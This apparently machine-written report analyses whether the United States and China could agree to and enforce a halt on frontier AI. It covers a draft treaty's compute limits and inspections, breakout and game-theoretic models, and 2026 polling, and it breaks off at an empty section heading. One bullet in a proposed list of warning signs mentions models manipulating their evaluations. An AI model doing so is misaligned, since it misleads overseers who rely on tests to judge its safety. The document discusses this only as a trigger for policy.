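# Political feasibility of major powers agreeing to and enforcing a frontier AI halt

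## What an enforced halt would require

A frontier AI halt is a proposed agreement among the leading AI powers, above all the United States and China, to stop developing more capable AI systems. No such agreement exists. Under one, inspectors would check that each side complied, and violators would face penalties. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and American and Chinese companies build most of them. Advocates mainly fear superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, because they think nobody yet knows how to keep it under human control. Some people with other worries, such as mass unemployment or a war between states afraid of falling behind, might also support a halt.

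In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, published a draft treaty of fifteen articles with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). Their premise is that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences put at least that probability on an "extremely bad" outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Readers who reject the premise can still judge whether a government would agree to each clause, because the draft specifies numbers, deadlines and who holds vetoes.

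### Compute, verification and breakout

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers against large amounts of data until it performs well. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit training compute instead. A developer can estimate it in advance, and at the frontier it requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips. An H100, the Nvidia chip usually used as a yardstick, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a single H100 running continuously at full speed would need about 32 years to reach 10²⁴.

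Verification is how parties check that others are keeping an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, split the work into keeping declared chips away from forbidden tasks, steering newly made chips into monitored buildings, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations require less compute.

A defector is a country that breaks the agreement, or stays outside it and continues the forbidden work. The other countries fear breakout, a dash to a decisive capability before they can respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calls the time they have to respond the response window, and points out that it shrinks during a pause even if everybody complies, because chips keep accumulating and a defector could use more of them. In his worked example, a country that starts six months behind a halted leader would need 12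 months to catch up if it defected at the start of the pause, but under six months if it defected two years later. The inputs are assumptions, several of them borrowed from a scenario, so the downward trend matters more than the exact figures.

### Four weaker measures

An enforced halt is a binding stop to building more capable AI, with inspections and penalties. People often use "pause" for arrangements that have little in common politically, so the table compares an enforced halt with the four measures most often confused with it.

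| Measure | Whom it binds | What it stops | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | One firm, by its own choice | Whatever the firm has promised not to do | Usually the firm itself |
| National licensing law | Developers in one country | Systems or training runs that the regulator refuses | That country's regulator |
| Incident hotline | Nobody's AI development | Nothing; officials use it to warn and explain | Nobody |
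| Verified slowdown | Rival states | Progress above an agreed pace | Each side checks the other |
| Enforced halt | Rival states first, then as many others as possible | All development of more capable AI | Each side checks the other, with penalties for cheating |

A pledge or a licensing law does not bind foreign rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Gan's estimate is longer, at 12 months, because a follower that has been learning from the leader slows down once there is nothing new to copy. Either way the time is short, and developers know it. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has indicated he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him. Licensing also requires a regulator that can tell a safe system from a dangerous one. The MIRI researchers think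 no regulator can yet do this, so they reject licensing as a substitute for a halt.

The hotline is easier to agree to than anything else in the table because it requires neither government to give up any capability. Scher and colleagues list a hotline among the steps that the United States and China could take immediately.

A verified slowdown is similar to a halt. The term became popular in July 2026 through a proposal under which companies in several countries would keep "scaling slowly and safely", as its authors told Axios' *First look* (2026). A slowdown would restrict economic growth less than a halt, but it would require nearly as much inspection. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments need largely the same machinery to slow or steer AI as to halt it, because in each case somebody has to know what the chips are doing. Barnett is one of the MIRI draft's four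 authors and hardly neutral, but the point seems right, because an inspector who must confirm that a training run stayed under a cap needs the same access wherever the cap is set. Governments can avoid this requirement only if they accept much weaker assurance, for instance through liability law or company safety reports.

### The MIRI draft in detail

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China join first and form the Executive Council, which can add members later. A technical body below the council runs the monitoring. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries' influence to bring in nearly everyone else, helped by a rule that bars non-members from owning large clusters of AI chips and by default refuses their requests to buy new chips. Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's AI chips, is a difficult case, so the draft copies the arrangement under which Taiwan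 lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The central rule is a ban on any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. The ceiling for further training of existing models is 10²³ FLOP, because copies of many are on the internet and governments can no longer prevent their use, only large modifications. For runs between 10²² FLOP and the ceiling, a developer must submit the training code and data beforehand and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone may train freely below 10²² FLOP.

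These limits are severe. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by the middle of that year between 50 and 100 models had already passed the proposed ceiling. The draft would therefore go further than a halt, because it would freeze existing models and push new training back below a scale that developers had already passed. The drafters chose a low number as a buffer against better algorithms, and they call their figures guesses. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, and those with a strict limit set it anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. With a thousandfold range, two governments could agree on the principle and still have most of the bargaining ahead of them.

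Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them where necessary, and submit a register of locations, quantities and serial numbers, which it would then update every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. The threshold of 16 follows from the training limits. At realistic but optimistic settings, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone with an undeclared cluster could run small experiments but could not practically reach the forbidden scale.

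A limit on chips is not enough by itself, and here the draft becomes more controversial. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that a cap on training compute would not pause AI progress, since better data and algorithms would keep improving models under the cap. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, while Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. The draft's forbidden level of compute is a hundred times the level that nobody monitors. Efficiency gains would close that gap in a little over four years at the threefold rate, and in under fourteen months at the sixtyfold rate. Sudden jumps are also possible. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute required about sevenfold.

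The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. The restricted categories are:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI markedly more capable or much cheaper to train
- techniques for spreading a training run across many small or distant sites, where inspectors would miss it
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body would sort work in these areas into "controlled" research, which may continue under monitoring, and "prohibited" research, which nobody may conduct, fund, teach or publish. Even people who favour a halt have not settled where to draw the line. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how states could check such a ban, using the MIRI draft as its model, but leaves the boundary open.

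Much AI use and development would stay legal. People could keep using the chatbots and coding tools that exist when the agreement takes effect. Companies could develop AI for medical diagnosis, drug discovery, self-driving cars and other specific uses, and the technical body could let some of these projects exceed the training ceiling. Chip factories would keep running under supervision. These allowances are the easiest part of the draft for a politician to sell, but they work only if the existing models are safe to run. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by being used. If a later model can do AI research well, inspectors would have to monitor how models are used as well as how developers train them, even though, as Barnett points out, a model that took 10,000 or more chips to train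 can run on a few. An agreement signed after such a model exists would have to either permit less or require far more inspection.

Proposals disagree more about how such an agreement should end than about how it should begin. The MIRI draft has no expiry date. A country may withdraw on 12 months' notice, but must spend that year giving up or disabling its large clusters. Finke prefers a fixed first period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. He would set the notice period at four months, which is roughly the fastest anyone has yet built a frontier data centre. A longer notice period better protects members from one that leaves, but makes it harder for them to get out in time if an outsider starts to overtake them. A leader deciding whether to sign would probably care about the withdrawal terms as much as about any threshold.

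The draft says "there is not yet political will to implement this agreement", since as of mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to stop. It argues that the will would come if leaders understood the danger, and it sketches a hypothetical path to an agreement. The path starts with a joint declaration and a promise not to strike first at critical infrastructure with AI-driven cyberattacks, moves on to confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs, and only then reaches limits. The draft supports its forecast of how leaders would respond mainly by observing that regulators tolerate only far smaller risks in the nuclear industry. That comparison shows what consistent leaders ought to do, which is weaker evidence than an example of leaders doing it.

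### Plan A

The best-known alternative is *AI 2040*, a long scenario published in July 2026 by AI Futures Project, the research group headed by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. It offers its plan, "Plan A", as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, declare their chips to each other and stop new training for a time while they negotiate. Development then resumes slowly, under a rule that every frontier company must open its algorithms to the others. It pauses again in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restarts in 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. The MIRI draft stops progress for as long as safety takes, possibly decades, and restricts research, while Plan A lets progress continue and makes research open. Kokotajlo's group takes a full halt seriously, under the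 name "Plan S", but doubts that it would last. *AI 2040*, as quoted in *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, says that even a well-run halt "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so" into another race, and that a covert project becomes more likely to succeed the longer the halt lasts. It concedes that someone who thinks a deal would be stable, and that more capable AI would not help much with safety research, should prefer the halt. The two camps therefore differ largely over how long a US-China treaty can survive, which is more a political judgement than a technical one.

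### Four political steps

Under either design, the leaders of both powers must want an agreement, settle on the same terms, and admit each other's inspectors, and someone must stop countries that cheat or stay out.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they are asking the United States to give up its technological lead, and both countries to forgo useful AI and impose losses on industry and financial markets. Opinion polls offer evidence of whether voters would accept this. The conduct of governments and companies offers evidence of whether officials are prepared to work for a halt, and past disasters and near-disasters suggest what might change their minds.

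Two governments can each want a halt and still fail to agree on one. Game theory helps show when rivals benefit from mutual restraint and when each does better by racing, while China's statements and its record in talks show whether the terms are close to acceptable there. The drafts already reveal one difficulty, which is how to settle disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that the scenario has no procedure for this short of the two presidents shouting at each other. It suggests that this may be no accident, because any tie-breaker acceptable to one country would be unacceptable to the other. A reply on behalf of the Plan A team invites better ideas and argues that even a loosely structured deal would improve on the present. The MIRI draft does have a procedure, under which the Executive Council acts only by consensus. This protects both countries from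 being outvoted, but it also lets either block a tighter limit when the technology advances.

Consensus causes more trouble at the third step. Inspectors would be present continuously at declared sites, but a surprise visit to a suspected secret site needs the approval of the whole Council, which at first means the United States and China, so the country under suspicion could block it. Each would still have its own intelligence services and would learn something from the other's refusal, though not what was in the building. Barnett expects particular resistance over military data centres. The best evidence here comes from arms-control treaties, which show how much access rivals have given each other, and from the chip supply chain, which determines how much inspectors would need.

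The draft's penalties for defectors begin with sanctions and extend, as a last resort, to military strikes on data centres. The closest test of whether such threats work is the record of earlier campaigns against forbidden weapons programmes in Iran, Iraq and North Korea. Control over the supply of chips is the main form of pressure that those campaigns lacked.

An enforced halt needs all four steps, so it is less likely than the least likely step. If each step had a 50% chance, given success at the earlier ones, the chance of a halt would be about 6%. That figure is only an illustration, and the conditional odds could be much better than even. A scare that made both leaders want a halt would also make them more willing to accept inspectors and punish cheating. Expectations about later steps also affect earlier ones, since a president who expects inspections to fail has little reason to want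 an agreement. Forecasts of a halt try to estimate the probability of all four steps together.

Some obstacles to a halt would also be harder to reverse later than others. Barnett lists the ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and grades each by how easily they could undo it. He grades the influence of AI companies, the refusal of inspections and the lack of enforcement as reversible. He considers society's growing dependence on AI and shifts in geopolitics difficult to reverse, and further progress in algorithms or the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. If he is right, leaders who decide late to support a halt could still overcome most of the political obstacles, but they would have to negotiate over smaller and more numerous clusters, and over models that need monitoring even when no one is training anything.

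## Whether rivals would agree and keep to it: the game theory

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Most arguments about whether rivals would keep to an AI halt are based on one of two standard games, the prisoner's dilemma or the stag hunt. A treaty is much harder to make work if the rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma.

In the prisoner's dilemma, which two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation devised in 1950, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both kept quiet than if both betrayed. In the AI version, racing takes the place of betrayal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, argued in 2024 that governments alarmed enough to consider a treaty would also see that a few months' delay could leave them behind for good, so the temptation to break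 any agreement would be too strong for it to last. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said in February 2026 that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" over limits on military AI, according to Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use*.

In the stag hunt, also called the assurance game, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each will hunt the stag if he expects the other to, because a share of the stag is worth more than a rabbit, and will otherwise go after a rabbit. Hunting together and hunting separately are both stable, because neither hunter gains by changing course alone. In this game a treaty mainly has to assure each side that the other will comply, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it has to remove the incentive to cheat.

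### A worked example

In this example, with illustrative payoffs, two countries each choose to halt or to race. If both halt, each gets 0. The winner of a race gets 10 and the loser gets −10. A lone racer always wins, and if both race, each has a 50% chance of winning. If either country races, there is also a probability p of a catastrophe that reduces each country's payoff by a further 100.

| What happens | Average payoff to the country | At p = 2% | At p = 20% |
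|---|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 10 − 100p | 8 | −10 |
| Both race | −100p | −2 | −20 |
| It halts alone | −10 − 100p | −12 | −30 |

At p = 2%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better whatever the rival does (8 rather than 0 if the rival halts, −2 rather than −12 if it races), so both countries race and get −2, when they could have had 0 by both halting. At p = 20%, the game is a stag hunt. A country halts if it expects its rival to halt, because racing alone would give it −10 rather than 0, and races if it expects its rival to race, because −20 is better than −30. The switch comes at p = 10%, where the expected loss from catastrophe equals the prize for winning.

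The threshold therefore depends on how bad a catastrophe is relative to the prize. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, puts the threshold at 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1% if it is 99 times as bad. (The first ratio is nine rather than the table's ten because the post assumes that a winner who loses control of its AI gets no prize.) Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion from premises that supporters of a race often hold. They argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival, a race risks both war and loss of control, and the real problem is a "trust dilemma". Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that conditions for cooperation can appear once a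 model of the race includes existential risk.

The philosophy teacher's post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, an opponent of the AI safety movement, who argues that nuclear deterrence does not carry over to AI. A country under nuclear attack can fire back, but a country that has halted cannot build a superintelligence in time to answer one that its rival has built in secret. Ash concludes that a halt makes sense only for people who think doom is much more likely than not. This does not follow, because a country deciding whether to cheat on a rival that has halted is in no danger of losing. How bad losing would be therefore does not affect how likely the country must think doom is for keeping to the halt to make sense.

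Ash's worry does matter to a country that doubts its rival. Let q be the probability that the rival will halt. In the worked example, halting is the better choice only if p × q is more than 10%. So a leader who puts p at 20% must think the rival more than 50% likely to halt, and a leader who puts it at 12% must be more than 83% sure. If defeat meant a loss of 50 instead of 10, the leader at 20% would need to be more than 75% sure. With fear of defeat included, the game is still a stag hunt, but each country needs more trust in the other before it will halt.

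The example also assumes that countries give up nothing by halting. If each gave up benefits worth 5, the threshold would rise to 15%, and below 5% both countries would prefer racing each other to halting together, so they would have nothing to negotiate. Donald Trump seems to see a large prize and a costly halt. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he said "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's term for AI, and opposed regulation that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

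### Leaders who disagree about the danger

One sceptical leader is enough to prevent a voluntary halt. Suppose one leader puts p at 2% and the other at 20%. The sceptic will race whatever the other does. The worried leader would halt if the sceptic did, but can see that this won't happen and so races too.

Two worried leaders can also end up racing. If both put p at 20% but each thinks the other puts it at 2%, each expects the other to race, so both race. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in Jewish World Review, thinks that without some view into each other's safety work, leaders on both sides "will understandably assume the worst". Intelligence reports or private talks could correct this mistake, but they wouldn't resolve a real disagreement about p.

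An enforced agreement could still attract the sceptic, who would get 0 from a mutual halt and −2 from a mutual race. But cheating without being caught would give the sceptic 8. If a country caught in time simply ends up in an open race and gets −2, the sceptic will comply only if the chance of being caught is above 80%. A leader who puts p at 5% needs only a 50% chance. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the less worried country more closely, and that country has less reason to let them in, since a deal is worth only 2 to it. An extra penalty worth 10 for being caught would cut the sceptic's threshold from 80% to 40%.

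### What a head start is worth

In the worked example a lone racer always wins. Careful development might do better than that against a faster rival. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, consider two countries that each develop AI either carefully or fast. Their subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace people in most or all economic and military tasks. The two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

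(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

where A and B are the payoffs for arriving first and second, x is the chance that a careful country beats a hurried one, and c is the expected cost of haste, which falls on both. With the worked example's numbers, A − B is 20 and c is 100p. If careful countries almost never win, the threshold is 10% again. If they win 30% of the time, it falls to 4%, because hurrying brings so little. This is one reason why a verified slowdown might be easier to keep than a halt: a country that develops slowly still has some chance against a cheat, and a country that has stopped has almost none.

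Abraham and her co-authors then let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Repetition usually helps cooperation, because a country that cheats now can expect retaliation later. But the game ends once a country builds AGI, so the others can't retaliate. As AGI gets closer, cooperation gets harder if the gain from building it outweighs the danger, and easier if the danger is greater, because the catastrophe is close as well. Leaders who fear AGI but expect it in the distant future may keep racing for the commercial and military gains along the way.

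Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add a gap in capability between the countries. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and calculate how bad a catastrophe must be, as a multiple of how good winning is, before each country prefers to pause. Suppose first that the rivals are level, the winner takes all and luck plays a small part. Their formulas then show that a mutual pause is stable at a multiple of about 1.6 or more, but that a country would pause while its rival races only at about 8.9 or more. If the leader instead has an 88% chance of winning, it would pause even alone at about 1.4, but the laggard would not join until about 3.6. Between those two values, the leader pauses and the laggard uses the opportunity to catch up, which they call "subversion".

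A halt is more feasible if the prize for winning the race is smaller. If the winner's advantage were 30% smaller, the multiple of 1.6 for level rivals would fall to about 0.8. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think the prize may be smaller than supporters of racing believe, because it is not obvious that the winner would gain a decisive advantage.

These multiples are low partly because two countries that both accept the "moratorium" in Roussel and colleagues' model keep competing, but safely, until one of them wins. A halt with no winner would offer the leader less, so the leader would have to fear catastrophe more to agree to it. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, although the paper concedes that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited".

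### Gan's model of an inspected pause

An agreement that both countries would sign today might not hold two years later. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a planned 36-month pause between a leader and a follower six months behind, and asks how long both would prefer to comply.

He begins with how the follower advances. Each month it gains whatever its own research produces, plus a fixed share of the gap between it and the leader, because knowledge spreads from the frontier. Gan calls this second source diffusion. His share is 10.6% a month, and at the start diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress. If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, catching up with a halted leader would take

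ln(1 + u) / δ months

where δ is the monthly share and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. A follower that learns nothing from the leader catches up in the time by which it was behind. A follower that gets four-fifths of its progress from diffusion needs about twice as long, which is how a six-month lag becomes 12 months.

The follower's catch-up time shortens as chips accumulate during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research, so the follower's potential research speed doubles every year. Its catch-up time falls to 8.6 months if it starts cheating after one year, and to 5.7 months if it starts after two. The leader's response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme.

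Gan gives survival a value of 1 and control over the future a value of 4. Each country expects half of that control unless one breaks out successfully. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. After he subtracts development costs, mutual compliance is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful breakout is worth 3.2, an open race 1.0, and waiting while the rival breaks out 0.6. Without monitoring, these payoffs create a prisoner's dilemma.

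Monitoring changes it. If inspectors find a secret programme within the response window, the other country restarts and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. The threat is credible because an open race, at 1.0, beats waiting, at 0.6. With these payoffs a 32% chance of discovery is enough to make cheating no better than complying. But a shorter window gives inspectors less time to reach 32%, so they have to search more intensively, and more intensive searches cost more. Each country will pay at most what it gains from cooperating, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. Both countries will therefore sign and comply only if

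breakout temptation ÷ response window ≤ gain from cooperating ÷ unit cost of monitoring

With a calculated temptation of 0.383 and Gan's unit cost of 27, the response window must be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9. From then on, the cost of deterring a breakout is more than either country would accept, even though the follower is no closer to the leader than when the pause began.

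The date moves a great deal when Gan changes his assumptions, as the table shows.

| Change to Gan's example | When both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | To month 18.9 |
| Both must do the same safety research, which inspectors verify | To month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | To month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | To month 10.9 |
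| Compute doubles every three months | To month 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55% of control from an open race | To month 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader, but is still six months behind | Never |
| Racing is far riskier, with an 80% chance of catastrophe | From month 6.1 to month 10.4 |
| Racing carries a 28% chance of catastrophe, and pausing much less | To month 0.1 |

The calculation stops at month 31.8 because too little of the pause remains for a cheater to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule. This does not mean that cooperation ends then.

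Among the inputs that Gan varies one at a time, the cost of monitoring and the growth of compute matter most. The monitoring costs of 1, 4 and 27 have no empirical basis. Negotiators could change the growth of compute. In Gan's equations, an agreement has a time limit only because the follower's research capacity keeps growing, so also freezing the supply of research chips would remove the limit. Plan A's second pause is due to last five years, longer than any period in the table, so it would probably need such a freeze or much cheaper inspection.

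Gan also assumes that a breakout succeeds once the cheater passes the frozen leader. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day and meets no response for 36 months does pass the leader, but the leader then restarts and still reaches top-expert AI first. If all that matters is who reaches top-expert AI first, the follower's breakout would fail and the leader would have much less to fear.

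Gan's standard of deterrence is also lower than a defence ministry would probably accept. A 32% chance of discovery removes the average profit from cheating, but a country that cheats still has a 68% chance of success. By his formula, cutting that chance to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring at the start, which is more than three times what either country would pay for.

### Whether shared fear would remove the motive to cheat

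In the row with an 80% chance of catastrophe, the danger itself makes an agreement impossible for the first six months. The leader would rather keep waiting than join so dangerous a race, so its threat to restart isn't credible and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible only after safety research has made a race more survivable.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI would reply that in such a world the follower would not want to cheat either. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that people who expect cheating imagine an AI with a 95% chance of bringing its creator wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They accept that some state might take that gamble. But they believe that nobody is close to being able to control a superintelligence, so building one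 would be suicide. They think leaders who understood this would sign a treaty and help enforce it out of fear for their own lives.

In the worked example, they are right about both cases. A lone racer gets 5 at p = 5%, so it will cheat, but it gets about −90 when doom is nearly certain, so it will not. The argument also works at a much lower probability of doom than theirs, because the motive to cheat on a compliant rival disappears at any p above 10%. But between 10% and near-certainty, a leader who suspects the rival of cheating still has a reason to race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* finds that halting becomes the safest choice whatever the rival does only when doom is certain, or at somewhat lower odds if the loser's AI could also cause it. Leaders would therefore have to share the belief and know that they shared it. According to the same post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk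 have both given a probability of 10% or more, and both run companies that are still building frontier AI.

The belief would also have to apply to a country's own programme. Suppose each government puts the risk at 20% if its rival builds superintelligence but at only 5% if its own scientists do, because it trusts them. Racing alone then looks worth 5, so both race even though they agree that AI is dangerous. People who run large projects are often this confident, and such confidence seems a more likely cause of cheating than indifference to human extinction.

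Success could also weaken the belief. A halt is meant to give safety research time. If that research cut p from 20% to 5%, countries would again gain by cheating while a serious risk remained, and the stag hunt would turn back into a prisoner's dilemma. Gan's result for matched safety research avoids this because he assumes the risk is lower only while both countries comply. If the same one-third cut applied to every outcome in his example, including a breakout and an open race, the response window would have to be 12.6 months. Only 12 months are available on the first day, so no agreement would be possible. That case is extreme, because a country that cheated would lose access to later joint research, but it would keep what it had already learned.

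Yudkowsky and Soares mention that North Korea broke international law to build nuclear weapons but has not used them. For a halt, the building is more relevant, because a state can own a nuclear weapon without firing it, but in their view nobody could own a superintelligence without setting off the catastrophe. They expect that some governments might fail to see the danger, so they want strict monitoring, with military force as a last resort, rather than relying on fear alone. Their argument about fear is best understood as a reason to expect fewer countries to cheat, which would leave the others with fewer to watch and more allies to help watch them.

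### Whether preset brakes could replace trust

Shlomit Wagman starts from the assumption that the trust will never come. A fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, she used to chair Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two governments leave aside their disagreements over surveillance, censorship and military use and agree only on which catastrophes to avoid. They would also avoid bargaining over how fast AI should advance. They would instead settle in advance on warning signs, and on specific development steps that each would slow or pause when the signs appeared. Her suggested signs include:

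- AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research by itself
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations
- sharp advances towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities
- unusual jumps in the use of computing power
- ways of developing AI that leave people much less able to see what it is doing

A promise to halt only if warning signs appear handles disagreement about p fairly well. A leader who thinks the danger is remote expects never to see those signs, and so gives up little by making the promise. A worried leader gets a commitment that would be much harder to obtain in a crisis. Agreeing early also removes one source of misunderstanding, because each government would know what the other had promised to do and when.

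However, the leaders would have to keep this promise at a time when breaking it may be tempting. If AI has begun to do most AI research, the winner's prize is close and even a short secret lead may be worth a lot. Preset brakes help only if the signs that trigger them also persuade both leaders that p has risen above the threshold. A sceptic who signed because the brakes seemed unlikely to matter may reconsider once they are triggered.

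The two governments would also have to recognise the signs. A jump in computing power may be visible from outside a country, but most of the other signs appear inside companies, and a country that wanted to continue could hide them or dispute what they meant. Wagman wants the brakes to apply when a dangerous capability is approaching faster than safeguards can keep up, and rival experts could easily disagree about whether that was happening. Somebody would have to settle the disagreement, which is the same difficulty critics found in Plan A.

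Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and asks only that cheating be "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly". In the worked example, deterring the leader who puts p at 2% takes an 80% chance of timely discovery, or a 40% chance with an additional penalty as large as the prize. Her proposal therefore needs inspectors but not goodwill, and it may need more inspectors than a simple ban on large training runs, which they could check mainly by watching chips. Scher and colleagues also assume that the parties do not trust each other, so they put verification at the centre of their draft treaty.

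### Limits of the models

None of these models shows how likely a halt is. A stag hunt has two stable outcomes, and the mathematics does not show which one countries will reach. The same is true of Gan's model, in which mutual racing remains stable even when monitoring is cheap and the response window is long. Countries that are already racing have to change course together, so it matters who moves first and whether the other side believes them.

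How bad a catastrophe would be is also an input to the models. Raising the loss in the worked example from 100 to 1,000 lowers the threshold from 10% to 1%. A government that gives great weight to future generations might choose a still larger number, while a president with two years left in office might choose a smaller one. People can therefore accept the same equations and still disagree about a halt because they put in different values.

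Each model also treats a country as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president also plays a domestic game with a four-year cycle, which can reward decisions that harm the country in the long run. Companies have their own interests too. A comment under *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* adds that an ageing leader might hope superintelligence would extend his life. The post's author replied that government leaders mostly do not think this way yet. Roussel and colleagues also expect that adding more countries would make a moratorium harder to sustain.

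The models also simplify what each country knows. Abraham and her co-authors assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and Gan assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. In his model any finding of a violation sends both countries back to racing, so a false alarm, if one occurred, could end an agreement that neither side had broken. He also counts only the money and effort that inspection takes. He acknowledges that some political scientists think arms control is rare because inspectors who can confirm compliance may also learn things that make a country easier to attack. If that applies to AI data centres, the burden of monitoring could be far greater than his figure, and spending more on inspectors would not reduce it.

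## Public opinion on slowing or stopping AI

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. About two-thirds back a pause when a pollster asks whether they support one, but no more than a third choose to stop when slowing down is also an option. A president who wanted a halt could therefore probably count on voters to tolerate it at first, but not on many of them to demand it.

### Five polls from September 2026

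AI was prominent in the news that month. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set rules. On 8 September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill and published the results the next day, according to Common Dreams. The British firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) presents a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16–18 September. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults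 on 24–28 September. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) summarises the findings. Quinnipiac University released its poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 30 September, and the Arabic news site El Balad reported further figures from it.

| Pollster | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | Support or oppose the Sanders–Casar bill | 68% support, 25% oppose |
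| Public First | Pause to reduce risks, or continue for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| CBS News/YouGov | How fast development should go | Most would slow it down; very few would stop it |
| AP-NORC | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly, about a quarter right |
| Quinnipiac | Stop until safety can be evaluated, slow down, keep the current pace, or speed up | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% keep pace, 5% speed up |

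Voters in both parties lean towards caution, Democrats more than Republicans. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too fast. Support for the Sanders–Casar bill was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans. Public First found that people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 preferred a pause by 58% to 28%, while Trump voters were almost evenly split, at 44% to 40%.

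Oddly, more Republicans supported a bill to pause AI than thought AI was moving too fast, and when Public First described a reason to continue, fewer than half of Trump voters chose a pause. One poll covered likely voters and the others covered all adults, but that probably explains only a little of the gap, and differences between the questions explain more.

### Why support for a pause ranges from 30% to 68%

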